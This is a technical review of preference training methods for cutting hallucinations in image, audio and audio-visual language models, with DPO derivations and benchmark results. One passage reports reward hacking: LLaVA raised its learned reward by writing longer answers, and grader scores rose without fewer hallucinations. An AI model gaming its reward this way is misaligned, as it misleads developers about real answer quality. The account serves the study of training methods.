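Studies using AVHBench appear to disagree about whether combining picture and sound confuses models. Kim and colleagues concluded that it does, after testing models with single inputs. Selvakumar and colleagues concluded that the picture hardly misleads the model, because accuracy on the benchmark's questions about sound was 75.6% with both inputs and 73.0% without the picture. Yet Mi and colleagues corrected between a third and a half of the errors on AVHBench by removing the competing input. Suppose that removing the picture had corrected a third of the 24.4% of answers that were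 wrong in the test by Selvakumar and colleagues. That alone would have raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points, so for accuracy to fall to 73.0%, about 11% of all answers must have changed from right to wrong. The picture can therefore cause many errors and prevent slightly more, which may explain the disagreement. An overall accuracy score would hide this, so testers should count both kinds of change.

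Mi and colleagues also found that the error can be corrected very late in the network. Accuracy improved when, in the last three layers, they moved the vector at the end of the prompt towards the one the model computes from the designated modality alone. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, these are layers 33–35, where Suharitdamrong and colleagues could hide the picture and sound without any loss. By then, the vector seems to contain what the model has taken from the clip, so changing the vector can still alter the answer even though hiding the clip can't.

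## Training image models on preferences between answers

Hiding tokens or moving vectors inside a network corrects a model only while the intervention runs. To change the answers it gives without intervention, developers train it further, often on *preference pairs*, the pairs of better and worse answers that DPO uses. Unlike instruction-tuning examples, each pair includes an answer to avoid, such as a description that is correct except that it mentions a bicycle that isn't in the image. Developers developed these methods on image-language models and later extended them to sound.

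### Comparisons, corrections and model labels

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) created LLaVA-RLHF by applying reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of text chatbots were already using, to the image-language model LLaVA. They describe the work in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*. For $3,000, crowdworkers compared 10,000 pairs of answers and chose the answer in each pair with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had fewer.

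Sun and colleagues used these choices to train a *reward model*, a version of the image-language model that produces a single number, r, instead of text. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a probability. The loss is small if the chosen answer gets a clearly higher number. Reinforcement learning then trained LLaVA to write answers with high rewards.

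The reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and LLaVA learned to raise its reward by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model facts about each picture, such as five human-written captions. They also reduced the reward for long answers and for wrong responses to questions with a known answer.

On MMHal-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.8 out of 6 both before reinforcement learning and after training with an ordinary reward model. That training did raise its score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general answer quality, from 86.3 to 93.4. A grader can evidently prefer the new answers even if they contain as many hallucinations as the old ones. With the facts and penalties added, the scores were 2.1 and 94.1. The gain on MMHal-Bench is small, and the penalties may have caused part of it.

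A choice between two long answers doesn't identify which words were wrong. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues had people rewrite the false parts of answers to 1,400 prompts, for example by correcting the time given for a clock. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers.

People then checked 146 answers from the trained model. The share with an object error had fallen from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any error from 74.7% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning on VQAv2, a collection of questions with human answers, accounted for half of the second drop, since it reduced the share with any error to 65.1% by itself. But it left object errors at 34.3%, so the preference training probably caused the drop in those.

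Human corrections are slow to collect. In *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an open model does the labelling instead:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt. Only the random sampling differs.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims, which become yes-or-no questions such as "Is the car blue?"
3. The labelling model answers each question from the picture. An answer loses one point for every claim that the labelling model considers more likely false than true.
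4. Two answers with different scores form a pair. Some pairs are dropped so that chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word in average length.
5. After training on these pairs, the updated model writes the answers for the next round.

LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained in four rounds of 4,000 prompts each, using preference labels from a 34-billion-parameter model. On Object HalBench, which uses CHAIR to check descriptions, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. The labelling model's rate was 12.6%. Human checkers, who counted every kind of error, found a smaller improvement, with the share of answers containing errors falling from 67.1% to 44.5%.

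The labelling model doesn't have to be stronger than the model whose answers it labels. When the 12-billion-parameter model OmniLMM labelled its own answers, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. This probably works because answering one short question about a picture is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake.

### From a reward to DPO

RLHF-V and RLAIF-V both use DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the same objective that reinforcement learning from human feedback uses:

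maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the input (a picture and a question), y is an answer, and r(x, y) is its reward. The model in training, π, gives the answer a probability π(y|x). The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of π from before preference training. E is the average over training inputs and the answers that π produces for them.

The second term penalizes the model π for moving away from the reference model π_ref. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over answers from π, and β > 0 sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards unusual answers for which the reward is unreliable.

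Dividing the objective by −β gives an equivalent problem:

minimise E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y) / β].

Now define a new model

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the expression to minimise becomes

E[log(π(y|x) / π\*(y|x)) − log Z(x)].

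The first part is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The second part doesn't depend on π. The best possible model is therefore π\*, which is the reference model with the probabilities of high-reward answers raised.

Solving the definition of π\* for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible answer, but training on preferences doesn't need its value. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices, assumes that a labeller prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x) term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

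The last step replaces π\* with π_θ, the model in training with weights θ, and looks for the weights that make the labellers' choices most probable. For a pair with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

Each logarithm inside the brackets is a *log-ratio*, which shows how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began.

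Suppose β is 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, and the log-ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected answer about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, so the loss was log 2, or about 0.69.

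The strength of each update is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.43 in this example, and above 0.5 if the model has moved towards the rejected answer. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly.

### A loss that can fall without the image

The DPO loss does not require the model to use the picture. If rejected answers mention bicycles more often than chosen ones, the model can reduce its loss by mentioning bicycles less often, whatever the picture shows.

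Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, tested whether direct preference optimization (DPO) improves a model's use of images. They deleted every image from 10,000 preference pairs and trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter image-language model, on the remaining text. On MMHal-Bench, it did about as well as a copy trained with the images. DPO with images had raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, and the similar result without them suggests that little of this gain came from better use of the picture.

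DPO also uses only the difference between the two log-ratios. Values of −2 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 as before, although the chosen answer is 0.14 times as likely as it was before training. Wang and colleagues found that the probability of chosen answers often falls during DPO.

Their method, mDPO, adds one term to the loss for each problem. In the formulas, q is the question, m_w is the original image and m_l is a damaged version:

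L_image = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|m_w, q) / π_ref(y_w|m_w, q)] − β log[π_θ(y_w|m_l, q) / π_ref(y_w|m_l, q)])

L_anchor = −log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|m_w, q) / π_ref(y_w|m_w, q)] − δ)

The total loss is L_DPO + L_image + L_anchor, and δ is normally zero.

The image term compares the same answer with the original image and a damaged one. If training makes the answer equally more likely with both, for example with a log-ratio of +2 for each, the margin is zero and the term stays at 0.69. With β at 0.1, the term falls to 0.55 if the log-ratio is +2 with the original and −1 with the damaged image, so the model has to respond to the difference between the images to reduce it. The anchor term penalizes the model for making the chosen answer less likely. At the same β, it is 0.60 for a log-ratio of +2 and 0.80 for −2.

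The table shows the results for Bunny. The last column gives the share of descriptions with an invented object.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO with anchor term | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO with image term | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (both terms) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

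The image term helped more than the anchor term, but using both was clearly better than using either alone. The largest gain was on questions about things that aren't in the picture, where the score rose from 0.83 without training to 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. This category has only 12 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

The choice of damaged image also affects the result. Wang and colleagues got the 27.0% in the table with what they call cropping 0–20% of the original, which could mean keeping or removing that much. When they used an unrelated image instead, the rate was 40.7%, probably because the model could distinguish the images too easily. Even a crop may leave a shortcut, because a model can detect that part of the scene is missing without learning to check whether the car is blue.

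### Choosing the pairs

Better preference pairs can help as much as a better loss function. Three studies trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on different data. Wang and colleagues used answers from a dataset covering 12 models, with GPT-4V's preferences as labels. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used the public RLHF-V and RLAIF-V datasets. *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues) used the model's own descriptions and had GPT-4V correct them with as few changes as possible.

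The table gives the scores before and after training. Lower is better in both columns.

| Preference data | Size | CHAIR score on AMBER | Hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from 12 models, GPT-4V preferences | 10,000 | 7.4 → 6.5 | 57% → 65% |
| Human corrections (RLHF-V) | 5,700 | 7.7 → 3.7 | 61% → 60% |
| Labels from open models (RLAIF-V) | 16,000 | 7.7 → 2.7 | 61% → 38% |
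| Own answers with GPT-4V corrections | 5,000 | 7.6 → 2.6 | 58% → 51% |

On the data in the first row, mDPO reached 4.4 on AMBER and 54% on MMHal-Bench. Plain DPO had a better AMBER score with each of the other three datasets. The comparison is rough because only the second and third rows share a training setup, and even those two datasets differ in size.

#### Who labels, and what they label

Preference labels are more reliable when the labelling model checks each claim separately instead of grading the whole answer. When the model in *RLAIF-V* graded whole answers, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting pairs, and training on them reduced the hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 54.5% to 53.1%. When the model checked claims one by one, agreement rose to 96.7% and the hallucination rate after training fell to 20.6%. With a smaller labelling model that also checked claims,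 agreement was 90.0% and the hallucination rate was 33.0%.

GPT-4V's preferences matched people's 92.3% of the time, but training on them gave a rate of 37.9%, worse than training on the smaller labelling model's preferences. Label accuracy therefore can't be the only factor.

Corrections also use human effort more efficiently than comparisons. In *RLHF-V*, training on 200 corrected answers reduced hallucination about as much as training on roughly 2,000 comparisons from the LLaVA-RLHF data.

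#### Whose answers

Preference pairs seem to work better when the model being trained wrote both answers. RLAIF-V tested this with prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 10.1% when both answers came from the model, compared with 25.7% when the chosen answer was human-corrected text, even though that text was more accurate. Human corrections probably differ from the model's answers in style as well as accuracy, so the model can learn to copy the style. Two answers from the same model have fewer such differences.

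A model can still benefit from preference pairs from another model. Training on the first round of OmniLMM's pairs reduced hallucination in four other models, including two versions of LLaVA-1.5.

#### How close the rejected answer should be

When a rejected answer differs from the chosen one only in its errors, the model has little else to learn from the pair. Xu and colleagues made such pairs by having GPT-4V change only the errors it found. In manual checks, its detection and correction of errors were 93.5% accurate. Training with plain DPO on 5,000 randomly chosen images reduced the share of descriptions with an invented object from 47.3% to 6.1%.

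Xu and colleagues then refined the training. They selected images for which the model's description changed most when they added noise, and gave more weight to severe errors. An error counted as severe if the model failed to recognise it in its own sentence, even after reading an explanation. They also made the model pay more attention to the parts of the picture where errors were likely. Together, these changes reduced the rate of invented objects in descriptions from 6.1% to 4.1% on CHAIR. The drop in percentage points was larger for open questions, where hallucinated answers fell from 51% to 41% on MMHal-Bench. The published scores don't include coverage, so shorter descriptions may explain part of the improvement on CHAIR.

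*Stage-wise* training saves difficult pairs for the end. In *Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift*, Xu (2026) first trained a model whose language component has 70 billion parameters on a large set of ordinary examples, then applied DPO with 50,000 to 120,000 pairs about hard cases such as spatial relations and barely legible text. Each rejected answer contained a small but plausible error. Some questions also had a false premise, such as asking about a car in a garage that has no car. For these, the chosen answer challenged the premise and the rejected answer accepted it.

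On 839 test cases, GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better in 32.9% and the baseline's better in 24.7%. With two other judge models, the gaps were 7.2 and 6.2 percentage points. These ratings could also reflect how informative the answers were, so they don't show how much hallucination fell. Xu also didn't train a version with more obviously wrong rejected answers, which would be necessary to isolate the effect of using rejected answers that are close to the preferred ones.

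#### Whole answers or single words

Plain DPO gives every word in an answer the same weight. RLHF-V gives corrected words five times the weight of the others, but this made little difference. In a test of 146 answers, 57.5% contained an error after training with plain DPO and 55.5% after training with the weighting on the same corrections, a difference of three answers.

Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty-aware DPO sets each word's weight automatically. Earlier methods gave more weight to words that depended strongly on the picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that this favours things the model already recognises. In their example, a model recognises the men in a picture but not the ships, so the word "ships" gets little weight, although the model would learn more from it.

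One method compares each word in a chosen answer with the word the model would predict in its place if the picture were blurred. Suppose the actual word is "ships" and the predicted word is "people". If the model gives "people" a higher probability even with the clear picture, it is probably relying on its language prior, so the method gives "ships" up to 30% more weight. In rejected answers, the method reduces the penalty on some words that depend on the picture, because a false answer usually contains correct details too.

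With LLaVA-1.5-7B and the RLHF-V dataset, this weighting reduced the share of hallucinated answers on MMHal-Bench from 60% with plain DPO to 48%. With the RLAIF-V dataset, the share fell only from 38% to 37%, so the weighting added little when the data already worked well.

The newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B also benefited. Plain DPO on the RLHF-V dataset reduced the share of its descriptions with an invented object from 43.2% to 30.6%, and the uncertainty-aware version reduced it to 16.7%. On MMHal-Bench, plain DPO slightly increased the share of hallucinated answers, from 49% to 52%, while the uncertainty-aware version reduced it to 41%.

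### Losses in detail and general ability

Some of these gains come from models describing less of the image. On AMBER, mDPO reduced the share of Bunny's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the descriptions also covered fewer of the objects in the image, 67.4% instead of 75.6%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, mDPO reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 34.7% to 24.5% while coverage rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.4%.

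RLHF-V's scores on LLaVA-Bench fell from 79.7 to 75.3 for detailed description and from 97.7 to 91.6 for complex reasoning, but rose from 89.3 to 93.1 for conversation. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-RLHF lost about one point each on POPE and MMBench, a broad multiple-choice test, while the 13-billion-parameter version gained 2.6 points on MMBench.

Other methods caused no measurable loss of general ability. RLAIF-V raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMStar, another general test, from 33.3 to 35.4. The full method of Xu and colleagues raised the model's MMBench score from 63.3 to 64.0. But multiple-choice tests like MMBench don't measure how detailed a model's descriptions are. Xu reports general benchmark scores for stage-wise training only from before the preference stage, and notes that the final model sometimes gives less detail when a picture is ambiguous.

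Preference training can also make a model miss more of what is in an image. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 90.0% to 86.2% with plain DPO and to 85.1% with the uncertainty-aware version. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to greater caution, because the model answered "yes" less often and so missed more things that were present. The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 71.7% to 79.1% with the uncertainty-aware version on the same dataset. Preference pairs that improve an older, weaker model therefore may not help a stronger one.

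## Preference training for models that also hear

An image-language model can lower its DPO loss without using the picture, and an audio-language model can do the same without using the sound. Models that process both images and sound have another shortcut, because the picture often reveals which description of the soundtrack is correct. Training methods for these models therefore distort or replace one of the inputs, so that the model must use the relevant input to recognise the better answer.

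### Distorted recordings

*Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) applies mDPO to the audio-language model Qwen2-Audio. It keeps the three parts of the mDPO loss but replaces the damaged image with a distorted recording. The audio term compares the model's confidence in the correct answer given the original recording with its confidence given the distorted one.

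They tried five distortions on two sets of questions. The DCASE 2025 set has multiple-choice questions, some about the timing of sounds and others about more complex scenes. AH Existence has yes-or-no questions about clips that mix three sounds over a background. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Distorted copy used in training | DCASE, all | DCASE, timing | DCASE, complex | AH Existence |
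|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 56.0 | 39.2 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Whole recording masked | 66.7 | 43.1 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| Played backwards | 67.1 | 44.1 | 75.6 | 83.0 |
| Random noise added | 67.4 | 43.8 | 76.2 | 81.2 |
| Short gaps | 66.6 | 39.5 | 76.7 | – |
| Some frequencies removed | 67.3 | 43.4 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Backwards, noise and frequencies combined | 70.0 | 43.8 | 80.0 | – |

The largest gains were 14.0 percentage points on DCASE and 27.4 on AH Existence. The choice of distortion made little difference on DCASE, where results for the five single distortions were within a point of one another. Combining three distortions helped more but also tripled the number of training examples. Scores on timing questions rose by only about five points at best. Two teams in the DCASE challenge scored above 60% on these questions after training on additional data.

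Much of the improvement doesn't depend on the distorted recordings. On the DCASE validation questions, the full method scored 71.4%, compared with 68.9% without the audio term. Removing the anchor term, which keeps the correct answer likely, reduced the score to 64.0%. Ordinary supervised training also raises the probability of correct answers, but Cosgrove and colleagues didn't train a supervised model on the same questions for comparison. On AH Existence, they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the label. An untrained model that wrote a sentence instead of "no" would be marked wrong, so some of the 27.4-point gain may come from learning the format.

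The audio term is also poorly suited to questions whose correct answer is "no". If a recording contains no dog, it still contains none when played backwards, but the term rewards the model for being less sure of "no" when given the reversed version. The method still scored 83.0% on AH Existence, above the 76.7% that Cosgrove and colleagues cite for contrastive decoding, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

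### Noise in the picture or the sound

Early preference training for audio-visual models was meant to improve descriptions of whole videos. *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024) used several rounds of preference training and a further tuning stage, which together reduced the total error rate (missed plus invented events) by about 40 percentage points for descriptions of whole videos and 20 points for descriptions of parts. In *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), the final model's rate of missed events was over 13 percentage points lower than the starting model's, and its rate of invented events was over 14 points lower. Since it also missed fewer events, the model didn't reduce its inventions simply by writing less. But the starting model couldn't process audio, which probably explains some of the drop in missed events.

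A model that describes ordinary videos better may still not use the soundtrack. The related model video-SALMONN 2 Pro usually left out the audible event when the soundtrack was swapped.

OmniDPO, a method from Chen and colleagues, trains a model on two kinds of preference pairs.

- **Text pairs** have one clip and two answers. Qwen2-Audio describes the soundtrack in words. Qwen2.5-VL, which can't hear, then answers a question about the video twice, once with this description and once without it. The answer written with the description is the chosen one. In one example, the chosen answer says that a band is singing for a music video, and the rejected one says that the band is posing silently for a photoshoot.

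- **Input pairs** have one answer and two versions of the clip, the original and a copy with random noise in either the picture or the sound. Training makes the chosen answer more likely with the original than with the noisy copy.

The loss adds a picture term and a sound term to the usual DPO loss, with equal weights. Both work like the image term in mDPO, but use the noisy copy instead of the damaged image. The chosen answer may still be correct for the noisy copy, but Chen and colleagues explain that the aim is only to make the model less sure when it has less evidence.

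Chen and colleagues built 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos. Two annotators reviewed each example, with an agreement of 0.82, and the team removed those the annotators flagged. After training, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on AVHBench rose from 74.1% to 84.4% for questions about the picture and from 67.6% to 77.5% for questions about sound. With the text pairs alone, the figures were 71.7% and 68.7%, so nearly all the gain depended on the noisy inputs. The model also answered "yes" to 67% of the questions about sound, down from 81% and closer to the correct share of one half.

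Training with only the picture term of the loss made the model worse at audio. The share of absent sounds that it correctly rejected fell from 78.0% to 63.0% in CMM's audio-only group, and the share of correct rejections fell from 90.5% to 66.0% in the group with sights and sounds that often occur together. With the full loss, both shares rose, to 83.5% and 94.5% respectively. A developer who applies an image method such as mDPO to an omni-modal model should therefore retest the model on audio.

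### Swapped soundtracks

Training with noisy clips allows another shortcut, because the model can learn to prefer clean clips without learning what to do when picture and sound disagree. A noisy recording of a barking dog, for example, still matches a picture of a barking dog. Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) criticize OmniDPO for this in *Don't Let the Video Speak* and use swapped soundtracks instead of noise.

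The conflict showed in their own test, where giving VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV more frames of each video lowered its accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%. Adding the soundtrack, however, raised its accuracy on questions about the picture from 61.5% to 77.2%.

Audio-contrastive preference optimization (ACPO) starts from ordinary descriptions of videos. GPT-5 splits each description into one of what is visible and one of what is audible. Suppose the street clip, with its silent dog and its siren, is given the soundtrack of a cooking video in which a pan sizzles.

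- In an **audio-attribution pair**, the model has to describe what it hears in the altered clip. The chosen answer mentions the sizzling pan, and the rejected answer describes the woman, the dog and the car.

- In an **audio-sensitivity pair**, the answer is the original description, "A woman walks a dog past a blue car while a siren sounds." Training makes it more likely with the original soundtrack than with the sizzling pan.

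The attribution pairs work well only if the soundtrack has changed. If it is unchanged, the model can find the right description of the sound from the picture. The version with the unchanged soundtrack had the lowest accuracy of the attribution variants tested.

Training on the sensitivity pairs lowers the probability of the whole original description, even though most of it concerns the woman, the dog and the car and remains true with the new soundtrack. This may be why models trained only on these pairs became worse than the untrained model at answering questions about the picture. Baid and colleagues found that the full method, which mixes 60% audio-contrastive pairs with 40% OmniDPO-style pairs, avoided this decline.

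ACPO training updated only the audio adapter of VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV, using 5,000 pairs, and took about three hours on one processor. Accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sound rose from 74.0% to 79.9%. Supervised training reached 76.2%, plain DPO 76.0% and a reimplementation of OmniDPO 78.4%, 1.5 points below ACPO. The model also became less likely to report a sound, and its recall of real sounds fell from 88.5% to 82.8%.

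The difference was larger in CMM's visual-dominance group, where the picture is most misleading. The share of absent sounds that the model rejected rose from 64.5% to 82.0%, compared with 77.5% for OmniDPO. The model's recognition of real sounds fell by 1.5 points.

ACPO also improved descriptions of sound. For clips with swapped soundtracks, the CIDEr score, which measures overlap with the reference, rose from 13.1 to 30.6, compared with 18.9 for OmniDPO. Some of ACPO's gain may come from format, since it trained on descriptions of sound alone, while the supervised model trained on joint descriptions. The ACPO-trained model still missed a brief clink of coins behind speech.

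The same pairs raised accuracy on questions about sound from 66.7% to 69.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 63.2% to 68.8% for video-SALMONN 2. For these two models, Baid and colleagues also trained small additions to the language model.

### MoD-DPO: pairs from separate captions

ACPO trains a model to respond to changes in the soundtrack, but its loss has no term that trains the model to keep its answer when only an irrelevant input changes. Chaubey and colleagues added such a term in modality-decoupled direct preference optimization (MoD-DPO), which treats picture and sound symmetrically. They build its preference pairs in three steps.

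1. Describe the inputs separately. GPT-4o describes frames from the video, and an image-tagging program lists the objects in them. Audio Flamingo 3 describes the soundtrack without the picture. In most cases, Chaubey and colleagues also combine the picture of one clip with the sound of another.

2. Write questions about one modality. Some ask for a description of only what is visible or only what is audible. Others ask whether a particular thing is visible or making a sound. To choose these things, GPT-4o sorts the contents of each clip by whether they are in view and whether they make a sound.

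3. Write the two answers. GPT-4o bases the chosen answer on the modality that the question concerns and the rejected answer on the other one.

In each preference pair, the rejected answer is the mistake a model would make if it used the wrong input. For a question about whether a sewing machine is visible, the chosen answer mentions the close-up of the machine stitching a cap, while the rejected answer says that a machine can be heard but not seen. An unrelated answer would be easier to reject because the model could do so without deciding between picture and sound. When Chaubey and colleagues used unrelated rejected answers, average accuracy on AVHBench was 77.9% instead of 80.4%.

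This procedure produced 18,112 pairs from 10,854 videos. GPT-4o checked the questions, but the published procedure includes no human review. If Audio Flamingo 3 describes a sound that isn't in the video, the chosen answer can therefore contain the same error. Some rejected answers are strange. In one clip, a dog pants and the question is whether the chair is making a sound, but the rejected answer includes "The dog can be seen barking on the noisy chair."

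### Stability and sensitivity

Suppose a question asks whether the dog in the street clip is making a sound. A good model should give the same answer if someone damages the picture, but its answer should change if someone damages the sound. MoD-DPO adds both requirements to the objective from which DPO is derived:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β_inv KL(π ‖ π_v′) + β_sens KL(π ‖ π_a′).

π is the model's distribution over answers when both inputs are intact, π_v′ when the picture is damaged, and π_a′ when the sound is damaged. For a question about the sound, the *stability* term, with strength β_inv, penalizes the model if damage to the picture changes its answers, and the *sensitivity* term, with strength β_sens, rewards it if damage to the sound changes them. For a question about the picture, v′ and a′ are swapped.

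Chaubey and colleagues set β to 0.1, β_sens to 0.05 and β_inv to 0.02. They kept β_inv low because the other modality can contain useful evidence. For example, a bark can help confirm that a blurry animal is a dog. Raising β_inv above 0.02 made the results clearly worse.

The sensitivity term rewards any change in the answer, including a change to a confident wrong answer. When the sound is damaged, the best answer would often be "I can't tell."

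#### The fixed-target assumption

Plain DPO compares the model with a frozen reference. In MoD-DPO, π_v′ and π_a′ come from the model being trained, so they change whenever its weights change, which makes the objective hard to solve exactly. Chaubey and colleagues therefore assume both stay fixed during each training step. They recompute both terms at the next step but don't backpropagate through them.

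With this assumption, the derivation follows the one for DPO. Let D be the model's log-ratio between the two answers, log[π(y_w) / π(y_l)], and let D_ref, D_v′ and D_a′ be the same quantity for the reference model, the damaged picture and the damaged sound. For a question about sound, the loss is

L_MoD = −log σ(τD − βD_ref − β_inv D_v′ + β_sens D_a′).

The full loss adds the corresponding expression for questions about the picture, and training alternates between the two kinds of question.

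The published value of τ has a sign error. Solving the objective gives τ = β + β_inv − β_sens, or 0.07, but the paper has β + β_inv + β_sens, or 0.17. The larger value adds 0.1 × D inside the brackets. This extra term rewards preferring the chosen answer and doesn't depend on the reference model or the damaged inputs. The resulting loss can still train a model, but it doesn't follow from the stated objective, and some of the method's gains could come from the extra term.

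Under this assumption, training doesn't adjust the weights through D_v′ and D_a′, so the loss never directly changes how the model answers damaged clips. These quantities only affect how strongly each pair counts.

Consider two pairs at the start of training, when the model equals its reference. In both, it slightly prefers the correct answer, with D = D_ref = 1. In the first pair, a damaged picture raises the log-ratio to 3, because the visible dog no longer misleads the model, and damaged sound lowers it to −2. With the published τ, the margin is

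0.17 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.02 × 3 + 0.05 × (−2) = −0.09,

and the strength of the update is σ(0.09), or about 0.52. In the second pair, damage to either input leaves the log-ratio at 1. The margin is 0.10 and the strength is about 0.48. Training therefore gives roughly 10% more weight to the pair for which the sound matters and the picture misleads. For long descriptions, the log-ratios and the differences in weight can be much larger.

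OmniDPO adjusts the weights through the noisy inputs, which takes more computation per step. Chaubey and colleagues estimate that MoD-DPO needed less than half as much total training computation as OmniDPO.

#### The language-prior penalty

The version with the best results, MoD-DPO++, also has a penalty for answers that the model could give from the question alone. The published loss is

L_MoD++ = L_MoD − γ log[π_ref(y_w|q) / π_ref(y_l|q)],

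where γ is 0.05 and the reference model receives only the text of the question.

In this form, the penalty can't affect training, because the reference model is frozen and the added term is therefore a constant for each pair. Inside the sigmoid, it would change how much each pair counts. Either the code differs from the formula, or the small differences between MoD-DPO and MoD-DPO++ come from chance variation between training runs.

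### Results of MoD-DPO

The table gives Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on the three yes-or-no tasks in AVHBench. Chaubey and colleagues trained every version on their own preference data.

| Training | Questions about the picture | Questions about sound | Whether picture and sound match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 77.4% | 54.7% |
| Plain DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 59.3% |
| OmniDPO | 85.3% | 80.8% | 61.5% |
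| MoD-DPO | 87.7% | 82.5% | 69.1% |
| MoD-DPO++ | 88.2% | 83.4% | 69.7% |

The largest gain was on matching, even though the training data contained no matching questions. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the format of the other two tasks. Familiarity with the format may explain some of the gains on those tasks, because the training questions about presence closely resemble AVHBench's. But it can't explain the lead over the plain DPO model, which was trained on the same questions with four times as many passes through the data.

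MiniCPM-o 2.6 improved from 83.4% to 87.3% on the picture, from 74.5% to 79.5% on sound and from 54.3% to 60.7% on matching.

Plain DPO barely changed the scores on CMM. Before training, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 86.4% of the things that were present and rejected 84.6% of those that were absent. After plain DPO, it recognised 85.2% and still rejected 84.6%. MoD-DPO++ raised the two figures to 89.2% and 87.2%. In the visual-dominance group, plain DPO reduced the share of correct rejections from 67.7% to 63.5%, while MoD-DPO++ raised it to 75.1%. Pairs with a well-chosen rejected answer were evidently not enough to improve these results without the extra terms in the loss.

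These results can't be combined with the earlier ones for OmniDPO. Chen and colleagues reported 84.4% and 77.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni after their training, almost exactly what Chaubey and colleagues measured before any further training. Differences in prompts, software or how answers were interpreted may explain this. We would also need the error rates for present and absent sounds to tell whether higher accuracy means fewer invented sounds.

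#### Which parts helped

The next table gives the average accuracy over the three AVHBench tasks when Qwen2.5-Omni trains with only some of the additions.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| Plain DPO | 74.5% |
| Language-prior penalty only | 73.9% |
| Stability only | 76.0% |
| Sensitivity only | 77.0% |
| Stability and sensitivity | 79.7% |
| All three | 80.4% |

Chaubey and colleagues measure their three additions against the untrained model. Plain DPO is a better baseline because it is the same method without the additions. Compared with plain DPO, adding stability raised the score by 1.5 points, adding sensitivity raised it by 2.5, and adding both raised it by more than 5. Adding only the penalty lowered it slightly.

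Chaubey and colleagues say the penalty reduces the influence of the language prior, but the evidence is weak. On CMM's language-dominance group, adding the penalty to MoD-DPO raised recognition by 1.0 point and correct rejections by 0.7. With 200 questions in each half, these gains amount to about one or two answers each. Correct rejections rose more in the audio-only group, by 2.6 points.

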